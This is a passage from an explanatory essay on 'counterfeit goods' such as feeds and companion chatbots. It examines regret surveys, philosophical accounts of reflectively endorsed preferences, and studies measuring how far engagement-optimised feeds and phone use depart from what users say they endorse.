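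The last two rows of the table are also hard to reconcile. More TikTok users would have chosen a campus-wide break than said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while for Instagram the difference ran the other way. A month off is a much smaller thing to want than a world without the product, which could explain the TikTok result but not the Instagram one. People who gave one answer tended to give the other, so both questions probably measure something real. But the share of people who want to be rid of a product can evidently change a good deal with the wording.

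### A trap need not be hollow

People may wish a product did not exist even if it is not a counterfeit good. They can be trapped into using it simply because being left out gets worse as more people join, even if nobody lacks self-control or is mistaken about what the product offers.

Suppose some friends arrange all their evenings out in an Instagram group chat. They would all prefer to go back to phoning one another, but anyone who left the chat on their own would miss out on the evenings. They are trapped, even though the evenings are as good as ever. Something can also be hollow without being a trap. Someone who keeps playing solitaire long after it has become boring, for example, does not do so because other people play it.

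The payments in the experiment suggest that TikTok does offer people something. Even when other participating students would also get an offer to quit, users needed $39 on average to do without it. They might have valued its entertainment, or contact with people elsewhere. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some might also have enjoyed being among the few on campus who still had access. Whatever the reason, agreeing to quit together might not end the trap, because each student would be tempted to come back once the others had left.

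The economists found similar wishes about products that clearly work. In a survey of 500 Americans, 91 percent of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. Feeling pressure to replace an iPhone does not make it worse at making calls. Among people who owned luxury-brand products, 44 percent would have preferred a world without those brands.

Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps much more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if they left alone. This would make sense if they partly valued other people's company, which they can keep to some extent by leaving together. Someone who wants everyone to leave TikTok may therefore want the same good on another app.

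A product can still be both a trap and a compulsion. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it. Among these Instagram users, 76 percent mentioned fear of missing out and 11 percent mentioned addiction. Among the TikTok users, the figures were 40 and 33 percent. Addiction suggests that something may be wrong with the activity, while fear of missing out doesn't necessarily. A poll on only whether people wish TikTok didn't exist would not separate the two reasons.

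### What else the person could have done

When someone regrets an evening, they are comparing it with another evening they could have had. How strongly they regret it therefore depends partly on the alternative, which economists call the opportunity cost.

Ahmed and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their participants regretted sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. about 0.3 points more than sessions at other times, after allowing for length, perhaps because they could have been sleeping instead. They also regretted sessions 0.18 points more when they had just been using a productivity app such as Outlook, but that difference could be due to chance. In interviews, several people said they mostly regretted using social media when they were avoiding something they had to do.

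Someone might regret watching ten funny videos at one in the morning but not regret watching the same videos at a bus stop. Similarly, a student who spends the night before an exam talking to a close friend may regret it, though the friendship is real. A test based on regret would wrongly flag that evening as counterfeit.

The opposite error may be more serious. A lonely person who would otherwise spend the evening in silence gives up very little by talking to a companion chatbot, so they may have little to regret. If such chatbots are counterfeit friends, the people who depend on them most could be among those with the least regret about using them.

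Researchers could reduce both errors by asking people what they would otherwise have done and comparing sessions with similar alternatives. They would then need to know what those alternatives were worth, which people may judge poorly because they never experienced them.

### Hindsight and fashion

People also judge their choices by how things turned out. Guo and colleagues distinguish process regret, which comes from deciding badly, from outcome regret, which comes from disliking the result. Someone who catches flu at a friend's birthday dinner may regret going, although the dinner offered real friendship and going was a sensible decision. A gambler who breaks a promise to themselves not to gamble that night may not regret it if they win.

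Hindsight is useful when it brings relevant facts. If a supposed friend disappears as soon as they get a loan, the lender learns that their earlier evenings together were worth less than they seemed. But people's answers can also depend on how long researchers wait before asking. An adult learning the piano may regret an hour of clumsy practice that same night, because they could have watched a film. Twenty years later, they may regret giving up the piano. Anyone who collects judgements in hindsight, whether for a survey or to train an AI system, has to choose a delay, and a different delay could reverse the result.

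People may also regret things because they have learned that they are supposed to. Ferguson suggests that regrets about social media may reflect "current panics" more than anything that matters in people's lives. Young people have heard a lot of criticism of these platforms. Bursztyn and colleagues note that 34 American states restrict or prohibit phones in schools, and that Australia has banned children under 16 from having social media accounts. Someone who has heard for years that TikTok wastes time can easily repeat that to a pollster, but hardly anyone hears the same about practising the piano, even if they never improve.

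General guilt about social media cannot fully explain Ahmed and colleagues' regret ratings. Someone who felt guilty about social media as such would presumably regret all their sessions to a similar degree, but only about 20 percent of the variation in the ratings came from lasting differences between people. The rest came from differences between the same person's sessions.

But people could also feel guilty about particular activities. Scrolling through a feed has a worse reputation than messaging a friend, which might partly explain why people say they regret it more. To test this, researchers could compare places where people use the same app in the same way but hold different opinions of it. If regret varied with those opinions, it would be poor evidence about the app.

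### Counterfeits that nobody discovers

People cannot regret a deception they never discover. The man whose friends secretly despise him would report no regret about last night or the past ten years, so his false friends would pass the test. Conversely, a man with loyal friends might bitterly regret years of real friendship if a convincing liar told him that they despised him.

Regret surveys can also miss counterfeit knowledge, because people who think they have understood something have no reason to regret the time they spent on it. Deslauriers and colleagues' physics students wrongly felt that they had learned more from lectures, so a regret survey taken as they left class might well have favoured the lectures.

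Telling people the facts before asking them would solve part of the problem. A student could see their score on an unaided test and then say whether they regretted how they had studied. This might work for knowledge because it can be tested. For friendship, somebody would have to find out what the friends really thought, and after that there would be little need to ask about regret.

Information would help even less with the companion chatbot, because its users already know it isn't a person. Two users could know the same facts and have had the same conversations, yet only one might regret the hour they spent, because they disagree about whether a friend has to care.

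## What it means to endorse a preference on reflection

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of their own desire or activity after informed and unhurried thought. Two women might each enjoy an hour with a companion chatbot every evening and never regret it. One is glad to be someone who looks forward to these conversations, while the other wishes she wanted to phone her sister instead. They like the chatbot equally, but only the first seems to endorse using it.

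Endorsement is a judgement rather than a feeling, so someone can endorse an hour of piano scales without liking it. It also differs from regret, which is about a particular past choice. A student who spent the night before an exam talking to a friend may regret that night and still endorse the friendship. A stated preference is whatever a person answers when asked. It expresses endorsement only if the person knew the relevant facts and took time to think, and someone who taps a thumbs-up button may not have met either condition.

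### Wanting, liking and approving

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander adds a third category, approving, to the neuroscientists' distinction between wanting and liking. In this sense, people approve of a desire when it fits the kind of person they want to be. Any of the three can occur without the others, which gives eight combinations. In the table, wanting means feeling drawn to something, not merely choosing to do it.

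| Wanting | Liking | Approving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Dinner with a close friend |
| Yes | Yes | No | A cigarette that a smoker enjoys while wishing they didn't smoke |
| Yes | No | Yes | Club night for a chess player who looks forward to it all week, then spends it furious at their own blunders |
| Yes | No | No | One more game of solitaire, long after it has become boring |
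| No | Yes | Yes | A swim, for someone who enjoys it once in the water but never feels like going |
| No | Yes | No | Malicious gossip that someone didn't seek out but finds delicious |
| No | No | Yes | A duty visit to a gloomy acquaintance |
| No | No | No | Getting dragged into a neighbours' feud |

A test for wanting without liking would flag both the chess player and the solitaire player. Asking whether each person approves of their own preference separates the two. It also identifies the smoker, who would pass a test of enjoyment.

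Approval is a weak motive, though. Alexander argues that it mostly controls things that take no effort, such as telling friends that you are going to learn Swahili, and rarely gets anyone to do the studying. If so, people's behaviour will often fail to show what they approve of. Their announcements will show it better, but take very little effort to make.

### Willing and unwilling addicts

The best-known philosophical account of approving of one's own desires comes from a 1971 article by Harry Frankfurt. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. He gives the example of a doctor who wants to feel a craving for drugs in order to understand addicted patients, but does not want to act on it. A second-order volition is a desire for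 a certain first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts who crave the same drug. The unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he can sensibly say that a force other than his own made him do it. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, if his craving ever faded, he would do whatever it took to get it back. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should move him to act.

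An observer who only counted doses could not tell these people apart. The two women with the chatbot would also look alike to someone who only measured their use, though one resembles the willing addict and the other the unwilling one. The old friend from the four evenings does well on the test of reflective endorsement, since people are usually glad to want a friend's company, even after a hard evening.

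But Frankfurt was explaining what it is to be a person with free will, not what benefits anyone. The willing addict endorses his craving, but the drug may still be ruining his life. A man whose friends secretly despise him also endorses his desire to see them. The Pomona notes raise a further difficulty, which is that people's second-order desires may not always be what they really want. A gay man raised to be ashamed of his desires may wish he didn't have them, yet he might be freer acting on them than suppressing them.

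### Feeds and second-order desires

Brown applies Frankfurt's idea to recommender systems. Brown describes "volitional alignment", acting on desires that one reflectively endorses, as one part of being authentic. A lawyer who took up law to please her parents and longs to paint lacks volitional alignment, even though she chooses to go to work every day.

Brown argues that feeds undermine volitional alignment by design, and reproduces a simplified version of the formula that platforms use to rank posts. The formula multiplies the probability of a like by 1, of a comment by 3 and of a share by 10, multiplies expected viewing time by 4, and adds the results. Suppose a user would spend equally long on two posts, so viewing time can be left out of the comparison. A friend's holiday photo with a 20 percent chance of a like, 2 percent of a comment and 1 percent of a share scores 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.1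 = 0.36. An infuriating opinion with chances of 5, 15 and 5 percent scores 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.5 = 1, so the user sees it first.

The formula also subtracts points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. But the platform defines those categories, and none of the formula's terms represents whether this user wants to be someone who reads infuriating opinions.

This shows only that such a feed ignores second-order desires, not that it frustrates them. Someone who loves cookery videos and is happy to love them may get the feed she would endorse. The harm falls on people whose first- and second-order desires conflict, and estimating how many there are requires measuring the gap between behaviour and values.

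Brown's remedy is to ask people what they want to see. Platforms could run surveys, let users choose between ranking services from outside companies, or offer a recommender that users instruct in conversation. Many users see little point in the controls platforms offer now, but Brown says this may not be true of more ambitious tools.

### What a better-informed self would want

A person might approve of a desire only because they are mistaken about the facts. In a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it contains water, when it contains bleach. Because of such mistakes, several philosophers have proposed that what is good for people depends on what they would want if they were better informed.

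In Richard Brandt's 1979 version, a desire counts as rational if it would survive a kind of treatment in which the person faces the relevant facts repeatedly, vividly and at the right moment. A chatbot user might picture every evening that the provider could rewrite her companion overnight and that the program gives up nothing to be with her. If her wish to talk to it faded, Brandt would call the wish irrational. A desire to see an old friend should survive a vivid picture of the friend's low moods. But vividness can also put people off good things. Someone who keeps picturing how their stomach will digest a meal may lose their appetite, although there was nothing wrong with wanting to eat.

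In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) replaces the treatment with an adviser. He imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and calls this adviser A+. Railton holds that what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it and longs for milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

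Railton asks what A+ wants A to want, rather than what A+ wants. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that he meant this design to avoid a known error in theories about ideal agents. For example, someone going to the cinema has good reason to look up the times, but a version of them who knew everything would already know the times and have no wish to look.

Testing for this kind of endorsement can reveal a deception that a test of pleasure would miss. The man with false friends enjoys their company, so his friendships pass any test based on enjoyment. But A+ knows what the friends say when the man leaves the room. If the man wants people to like him, and not just to feel liked, A+ would presumably want him to find other friends.

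That verdict depends on both the facts and what the man cares about. If he cared only about how his life felt, A+ might want him never to find out.

As with regret, information makes less difference to the chatbot user. But she may not know whether she would have seen more of her sister without the chatbot, or whether the provider designed it to make saying goodnight difficult. Learning either might change her mind, as might Kirk and colleagues' finding that a month with a warmer AI made no detectable difference to people's well-being.

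### Why correct a desire at all?

David Enoch, a critic of these theories, doubts that their defenders can justify appealing to what people would want if they had more information. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) illustrates his argument with a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, whatever the watch showed would be correct, and there would be nothing to fix. Similarly, if people's desires make things good for them, it is unclear why anyone should correct those desires first. A theorist who does so seems to assume that something other than desire determines what is good for people.

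Sobel replies that information shows people what an option would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have them rinse their mouth between flavours and vary the order. These steps improve the test, but the answer still depends entirely on the taster's preference. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a different marriage from the one she would have. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) notes that others, such as Lin, think an account of welfare doesn't need idealised desires.

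The dispute matters less for a test of counterfeit goods, because the test only needs endorsement to be evidence of what is good for someone, even if it doesn't determine it. However, Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, points out that it is hard to establish how good this evidence is without relying on some theory of welfare.

### Advisers who disagree or seem like strangers

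Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach is unworkable. crazy88 and a co-author summarise four of his objections. One is that people's outlooks change, so a person has a different possible adviser for each time of life, and these advisers may conflict. An adviser based on a woman at 20 might want her to practise the piano for four hours a day, while one based on her at 60 might want her to see her friends.

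The next two objections concern how an adviser could know enough. Perhaps people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life may make a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and then remembers them all at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. The last objection is that an adviser who had known perfection might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

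Connie Rosati doubts that people would have reason to listen to such an adviser. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's article that an adviser must be able to feel things that the person may not. For example, if the person hurts friends by listing their faults, the adviser has to empathise with those friends to understand the hurt. The adviser's wishes may then mean nothing to a person who lacks that empathy. Rosati also questions whether anyone could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity. Someone who could would have to be so adaptable that they had no personality left on which to base a preference.

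One reply, considered by crazy88 and the co-author, is to simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and have them bargain and vote like a parliament. They think this avoids Sobel's worries about conflicting advice and amnesia, though perhaps not the worry that the advisers would look down on ordinary lives. The vote also wouldn't have to be right every time, because it would be a reasonably accurate way of finding out what is good for someone, not a definition of it.

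A simpler reply is to require less information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments don't apply if the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) argues that what an informed self could reasonably want for someone is limited by what it could reliably convey to them. Fumagalli separates "ideal" preferences, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive ability, from "informed" ones, which require accurate information and considered judgement. He calls the ideal version untenable and defends the informed one. He adds that how much information a person needs can vary with the choice.

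This lower requirement seems sensible for decisions about how to spend an evening. Someone deciding whether to watch short videos would benefit from knowing how long she usually keeps watching and how she sleeps afterwards, but she doesn't need to have lived every possible life. However, the lower requirement can miss a deception that an all-knowing adviser, whom nobody can actually consult, would catch. The man with false friends may already know everything he could reasonably find out, in which case he would endorse their company.

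### Approval that flatters

People tend to approve of what makes them look good to themselves. Brown quotes a passage by Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar about someone who falls for clickbait but would prefer not to, because they care about being productive, following important news and spending less time on screens. These are all respectable wishes, and fewer people would say they wished they were sillier, even though some might be better off if they were.

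Reflection can therefore produce false alarms about rest and play. A nurse who laughs at animal videos for half an hour after a shift might call it wasted time, even though it was what she needed. Reflection can also produce false passes. Someone who likes to think of himself as a reader may approve of working through thick history books from which he learns almost nothing.

Better information would help both of them. The nurse could compare how she felt on evenings with and without the videos, and the reader could take a test. Asking the nurse what she would want for a colleague after the same shift might also help, because her own image would matter less. Giving people longer to think may not help, because it also gives them time to come up with a more respectable answer.

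### Approval that circumstances or products have shaped

People with poor options often learn to want less. A lonely man who says that a chatbot is all the company he needs may have stopped hoping for anything better. Fumagalli lists such adaptation among the reasons critics give for not equating welfare with satisfying people's actual preferences. Information may not fully correct the adaptation, because someone who has been alone for years may find it hard to imagine having friends.

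The man may nevertheless be right to endorse the chatbot. If he is housebound and nobody visits, it could be the best company available. Railton's A+, advising him for his actual circumstances, might well want him to keep talking to it. That would show that the conversations are worth having in his situation, but it wouldn't show that they are friendship, because someone can sensibly endorse a substitute while knowing that it is one. A researcher could find out whether he regards the chatbot as a substitute by asking what he would choose if a neighbour offered to visit every evening.

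A product can also change what its users approve of. In the month-long AI trial, people who had used a warm version ended up more inclined to seek AI companionship. They may have discovered something they valued, or the AI may have lowered their standards.

Brown gives an example of products helping someone discover what she wants. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Casey Doyle objects that people who rely on algorithms to learn about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that House answered the question the recommendations raised herself, rather than deferring to them.

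But recommendations can also mislead. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her conservative relatives, but the content appeared mainly because of where she lives. An explanation would have prevented this mistake, so Brown wants recommenders to include an explanation of what "users like you" means. Giving users complete control might not work as well, since House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist.

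Farah's case suggests that we can test whether a product has distorted someone's approval by explaining how it influenced them and seeing whether they still approve. House might well have stood by her conclusion whatever the reason for the playlist. A chatbot user could likewise learn that the provider had trained her companion to keep people coming back, and then reconsider. Such an explanation can expose a trick, but it can't fully undo the effect of a month spent getting used to the product.

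### Is the reflective self the true self?

Kleinberg and colleagues model a feed's user as having an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and count only what the thoughtful side wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to similar assumptions in economics. They argue that many behavioural economists treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Slow, reflective thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and may mostly assist it, so we can't assume that reflection alone could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences.

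In one experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. People who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than people who chose just after lunch. The time of choosing seems irrelevant to what anyone should eat next week, but that doesn't show whether choosing the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the mistake.

Even unlimited mental abilities and information might not settle which preference a person would endorse. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but these facts don't determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If reasoning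 leaves the choice open, he breaks no rule of rationality by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does.

Fumagalli replies that a theory of informed preferences needs no inner agent. It sets conditions on preferences, such as accurate information and consistency, without specifying how the mind produces them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a similar view. Fumagalli's main illustration is the approach of the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as clearly better for a person only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice varies with irrelevant circumstances, they leave the matter undecided, unless the person has demonstrably misunderstood the options.

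This answers the charge of inventing an inner agent, but it leaves many cases undecided. Suppose a woman resolves at nine in the morning to give up short videos, and at eleven that night she watches them happily. Her morning judgement isn't automatically the true one, since she may have forgotten how tired she gets. But if she thought while watching that ten minutes had passed when it was fifty, she was mistaken about a fact, and her morning judgement has a better claim to be the true one.

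Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Trusting friends who despise you is the same kind of mistake if you want them to like you. A chatbot user who knows all the relevant facts, but approves of her evenings on some days and disapproves on others, is more like SuperReasoner choosing between the cake and the fruit, because she may have no settled preference for reflection to uncover.

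## How far engagement departs from what people endorse

Many smartphone users, when asked to reflect, think they use their phones too much. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) asked 1,933 American smartphone users how they felt about their phone use over the previous three weeks. Only 0.5 percent said they had used their phones too little and 42 percent said the right amount, so more than half thought they had used them too much. On average, those who thought so would have liked to use their phones about a third less.

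Companies mostly see what people do, not what they approve of doing. If the difference is large and systematic, engagement is a poor guide to what people endorse. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a feed shows how this can happen, and three projects have tried to measure the difference.

### When longer sessions help and when they hurt

In the model, a person's thoughtful side still wants more after each item with probability *q*, and an item hooks the impulsive side with probability *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues call *q* the span of the content and *p* its moreishness. Two more parameters determine what a session is worth:

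- *v̄* is the average value to the thoughtful side of an item it still wants.
- *W* is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.

While the thoughtful side is still interested, each item leaves the person better off by *v̄* − *W* on average. Each item of overrun costs *W*. The expected net benefit of a session is therefore

*S* = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term is the gain from the items the person had a use for, and the second is the loss from the overrun. If *S* is negative, the thoughtful side doesn't open the app.

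Suppose *q* is 0.5 and *W* is 1, and a platform tries out increasingly moreish videos on two feeds. In the first feed, the videos become harder to stop watching but no better, so *v̄* stays at 3. In the second, they get better as they become harder to stop watching, perhaps because the platform picks funnier ones, so *v̄* is 3 + 2*p*.

| *p* | Average session, both feeds | Benefit, first feed | Benefit, second feed |
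|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 items | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 items | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 items | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 items | 0 | 3.2 |

The platform has data only on session lengths, which are identical for the two feeds. As *p* rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions on both feeds get 50 percent longer, but the person gets less out of the first feed and more out of the second.

A small increase in *p* leaves the person better off if

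*α*/(1 − *q*) > *W*/(1 − *p*)²,

where *α* is how fast an item's value rises with its moreishness. The left side is the extra value, added up over the items the person wants. The right side is the extra cost of overrun. In the first feed *α* is 0, so any increase in *p* does harm. In the second *α* is 2 and the left side is 4, so increases help until *p* reaches 0.5. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer while the benefit falls.

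A platform that keeps making the first feed more moreish will eventually lose the person. At *p* = 0.8 a session is worth nothing on balance, and if *p* rises any further, the person's thoughtful side gives up the app, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". In the platform's data, engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero without warning.

Engagement can also mislead when nobody has lost control. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the person, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Suppose *p* is 0 and *W* is 1. With concise videos (*v̄* = 6, *q* = 0.5), a learner watches two on average and comes out 10 better off. With padded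 ones (*v̄* = 2, *q* = 0.8), the learner watches five on average and wants to watch every one, but comes out only 5 better off.

A platform could find out how moreish its content is by adding breaks. In the first feed at *p* = 0.75, replacing one item in ten with a break shortens the average session from 5 items to 4.3, counting the breaks, and raises the benefit from 1 to 1.7. These breaks have no pull and no value, and they don't change the person's interest in the feed. At *p* = 0, the same breaks lower the benefit from 4 to 3.8, so breaks help people only when the content is moreish enough. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more and more users choose to add breaks while a platform is optimising for engagement, the platform can infer that its changes are making users worse off.

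The model assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are the person's real ones, which Infante and colleagues would dispute. It also assumes that people know before they start a session roughly what it will be worth, and that using an app today doesn't change how much they want it tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues' experiment tested the last two assumptions.

### Limits people set for themselves

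From March to July 2020, Allcott and colleagues recorded how long people used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their Android phones. At the start, the average was 153 minutes a day. The researchers gave a random 60 percent of participants a feature for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the phone blocked the app. Some people could override the block immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not override it.

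The researchers did not pay anyone to set limits. At some point, 89 percent of the people with the feature set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the last weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, they used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than people without the feature, or 16 percent less. They were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

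Economists call such a feature a commitment device, because it lets people restrict their own later choices. Wanting one is evidence of a gap between behaviour and endorsement, since someone who expected to stop when they meant to would have no reason to pay for a block. Paying for one is also better evidence than complaining in a survey, because the person gives something up.

People might still take up a commitment device because it confuses them or because they want to please the researchers, as other economists have found with contracts for future behaviour. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks, and that the people who set tighter limits tended to be those who had said they wanted to cut down. This seems a good answer to the worry about confusion, but a weaker one to the worry about pleasing the researchers, because the surveys encouraged people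 to set limits that matched their own ideal. Allcott and colleagues think the feature would have had a smaller effect without that guidance. About 42 percent of participants would not give up any money for the feature, and only 5 percent of the people who took the first survey were already using an app to limit their phone use.

About 12 of the 22 minutes people saved went to other apps on the same phone, which they had been less likely to limit. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have endorsed those minutes any more than the ones they gave up.

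### From 16 percent to 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of people's use of the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. That is about twice the reduction they measured, and the difference comes from habit.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a separate, randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted. Using the apps less also made people want them less, since the group still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the first three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the next three.

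In the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to these results, past use builds up a stock of habit. A share *ρ* of the stock, including the latest use, carries over from each three-week period to the next, and each unit of stock adds *λ* units of use. If people's self-control problems disappeared for good, their use would eventually fall by

(immediate fall)/(1 − *λρ*/(1 − *ρ*)).

The slow return of the paid group gives a *λ* of about 1.15 and a *ρ* of about 0.3, which makes the denominator about 0.51. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24 minutes a day. Dividing 24 by 0.51 gives roughly the 48 minutes.

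The 16 percent comes from a direct comparison between randomly assigned groups, but the 31 percent depends on the model being right. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits faded, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this and suggest that people may have become less motivated to keep to their limits. The 31 percent could also be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed all self-control problems, when many people could override them. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave higher figures.

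The experiment also suggests that people misjudge their future use. Even after being reminded how long they had recently spent on the apps, people without limits or payments underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. The thoughtful side in Kleinberg and colleagues' model makes no such mistake, so it never opens an app when it should expect to end up worse off. Real people might sometimes do so, which makes return visits slightly weaker evidence of benefit than in the model.

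By either estimate, people would still have chosen most of their use. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. They put the average loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. The effect varies widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. These figures describe 2020, before short videos had spread across the main platforms, so they may be different now.

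The brief also proposes distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones by asking what people would choose in advance. Both kinds lengthen sessions, but people deciding beforehand would choose to go without an addictive feature, whereas an engaging one makes them want to allow themselves more time. For example, someone might turn off autoplay for the coming week but keep a search tool that finds better videos. In the numerical example above, a person choosing in advance would reject the more moreish version of the first feed and accept the more moreish version of the second, at least up to *p* = 0.5.

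### Posts people say they want

A time limit shows how much someone wants to use an app, but not which posts they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked about individual posts in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all these tweets mixed together in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

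Overall, people said they preferred the algorithm's selection to a chronological list, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, which is a poor result against such a simple alternative. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

Anger probably explains part of the difference. The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than those in the time-sorted list, and they made readers angrier. The algorithm's tweets overall were also more hostile to one political side and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

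Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter selected.

But the feed of posts people asked for was also more agreeable to their own side. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. The fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This is a drawback if people read political news partly to understand what is going on. A feed that leaves out opponents' arguments could make someone feel well informed when they are not. It would then give them counterfeit knowledge, even though they asked for every post in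 it.

The tilt toward the reader's side may be avoidable. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so polite posts from the other side may have been scarce. When they broke ties between tweets with the same score by choosing the less hostile one, instead of choosing at random, the selection became much less hostile and no longer favoured the reader's side.

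### Values people declare

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a more general standard in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. The researchers looked at all the recent posts from accounts each person followed, and at which of these the algorithm was more likely to put in the "For You" feed.

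People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The correlation between how highly people ranked each of the 19 values and how often the accounts they followed expressed it averaged 0.30. The correlation between those rankings and what the algorithm amplified was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to favour posts expressing values that people ranked lower. It promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring, being dependable and protecting nature.

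The mismatch was mainly among Democrats, for whom the correlation was −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, they found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The algorithm therefore seems to have been roughly neutral for Republicans.

Replies may explain some of this. Posts that people liked or reposted generally matched their values, whichever party they supported. Posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), perhaps because they were arguing. Only 6.8 percent of engagements were replies, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too.

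Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation experimentally, and they had little data on replies. They had values for the posts in 961 engagements by 149 people. If 6.8 percent of those were replies, the analysis of replies covers about 65. Stanford's own article, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, goes further than the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts showed the opposite.

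X has since changed the algorithm. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who confirmed that angry replies to posts had been causing people to see more posts like them. Bier said that in July 2026 X began to give predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight, and that this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If Bier is right, the explanation was probably correct, but the 2024 figures no longer describe what X's users see.

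### Why the three gaps differ

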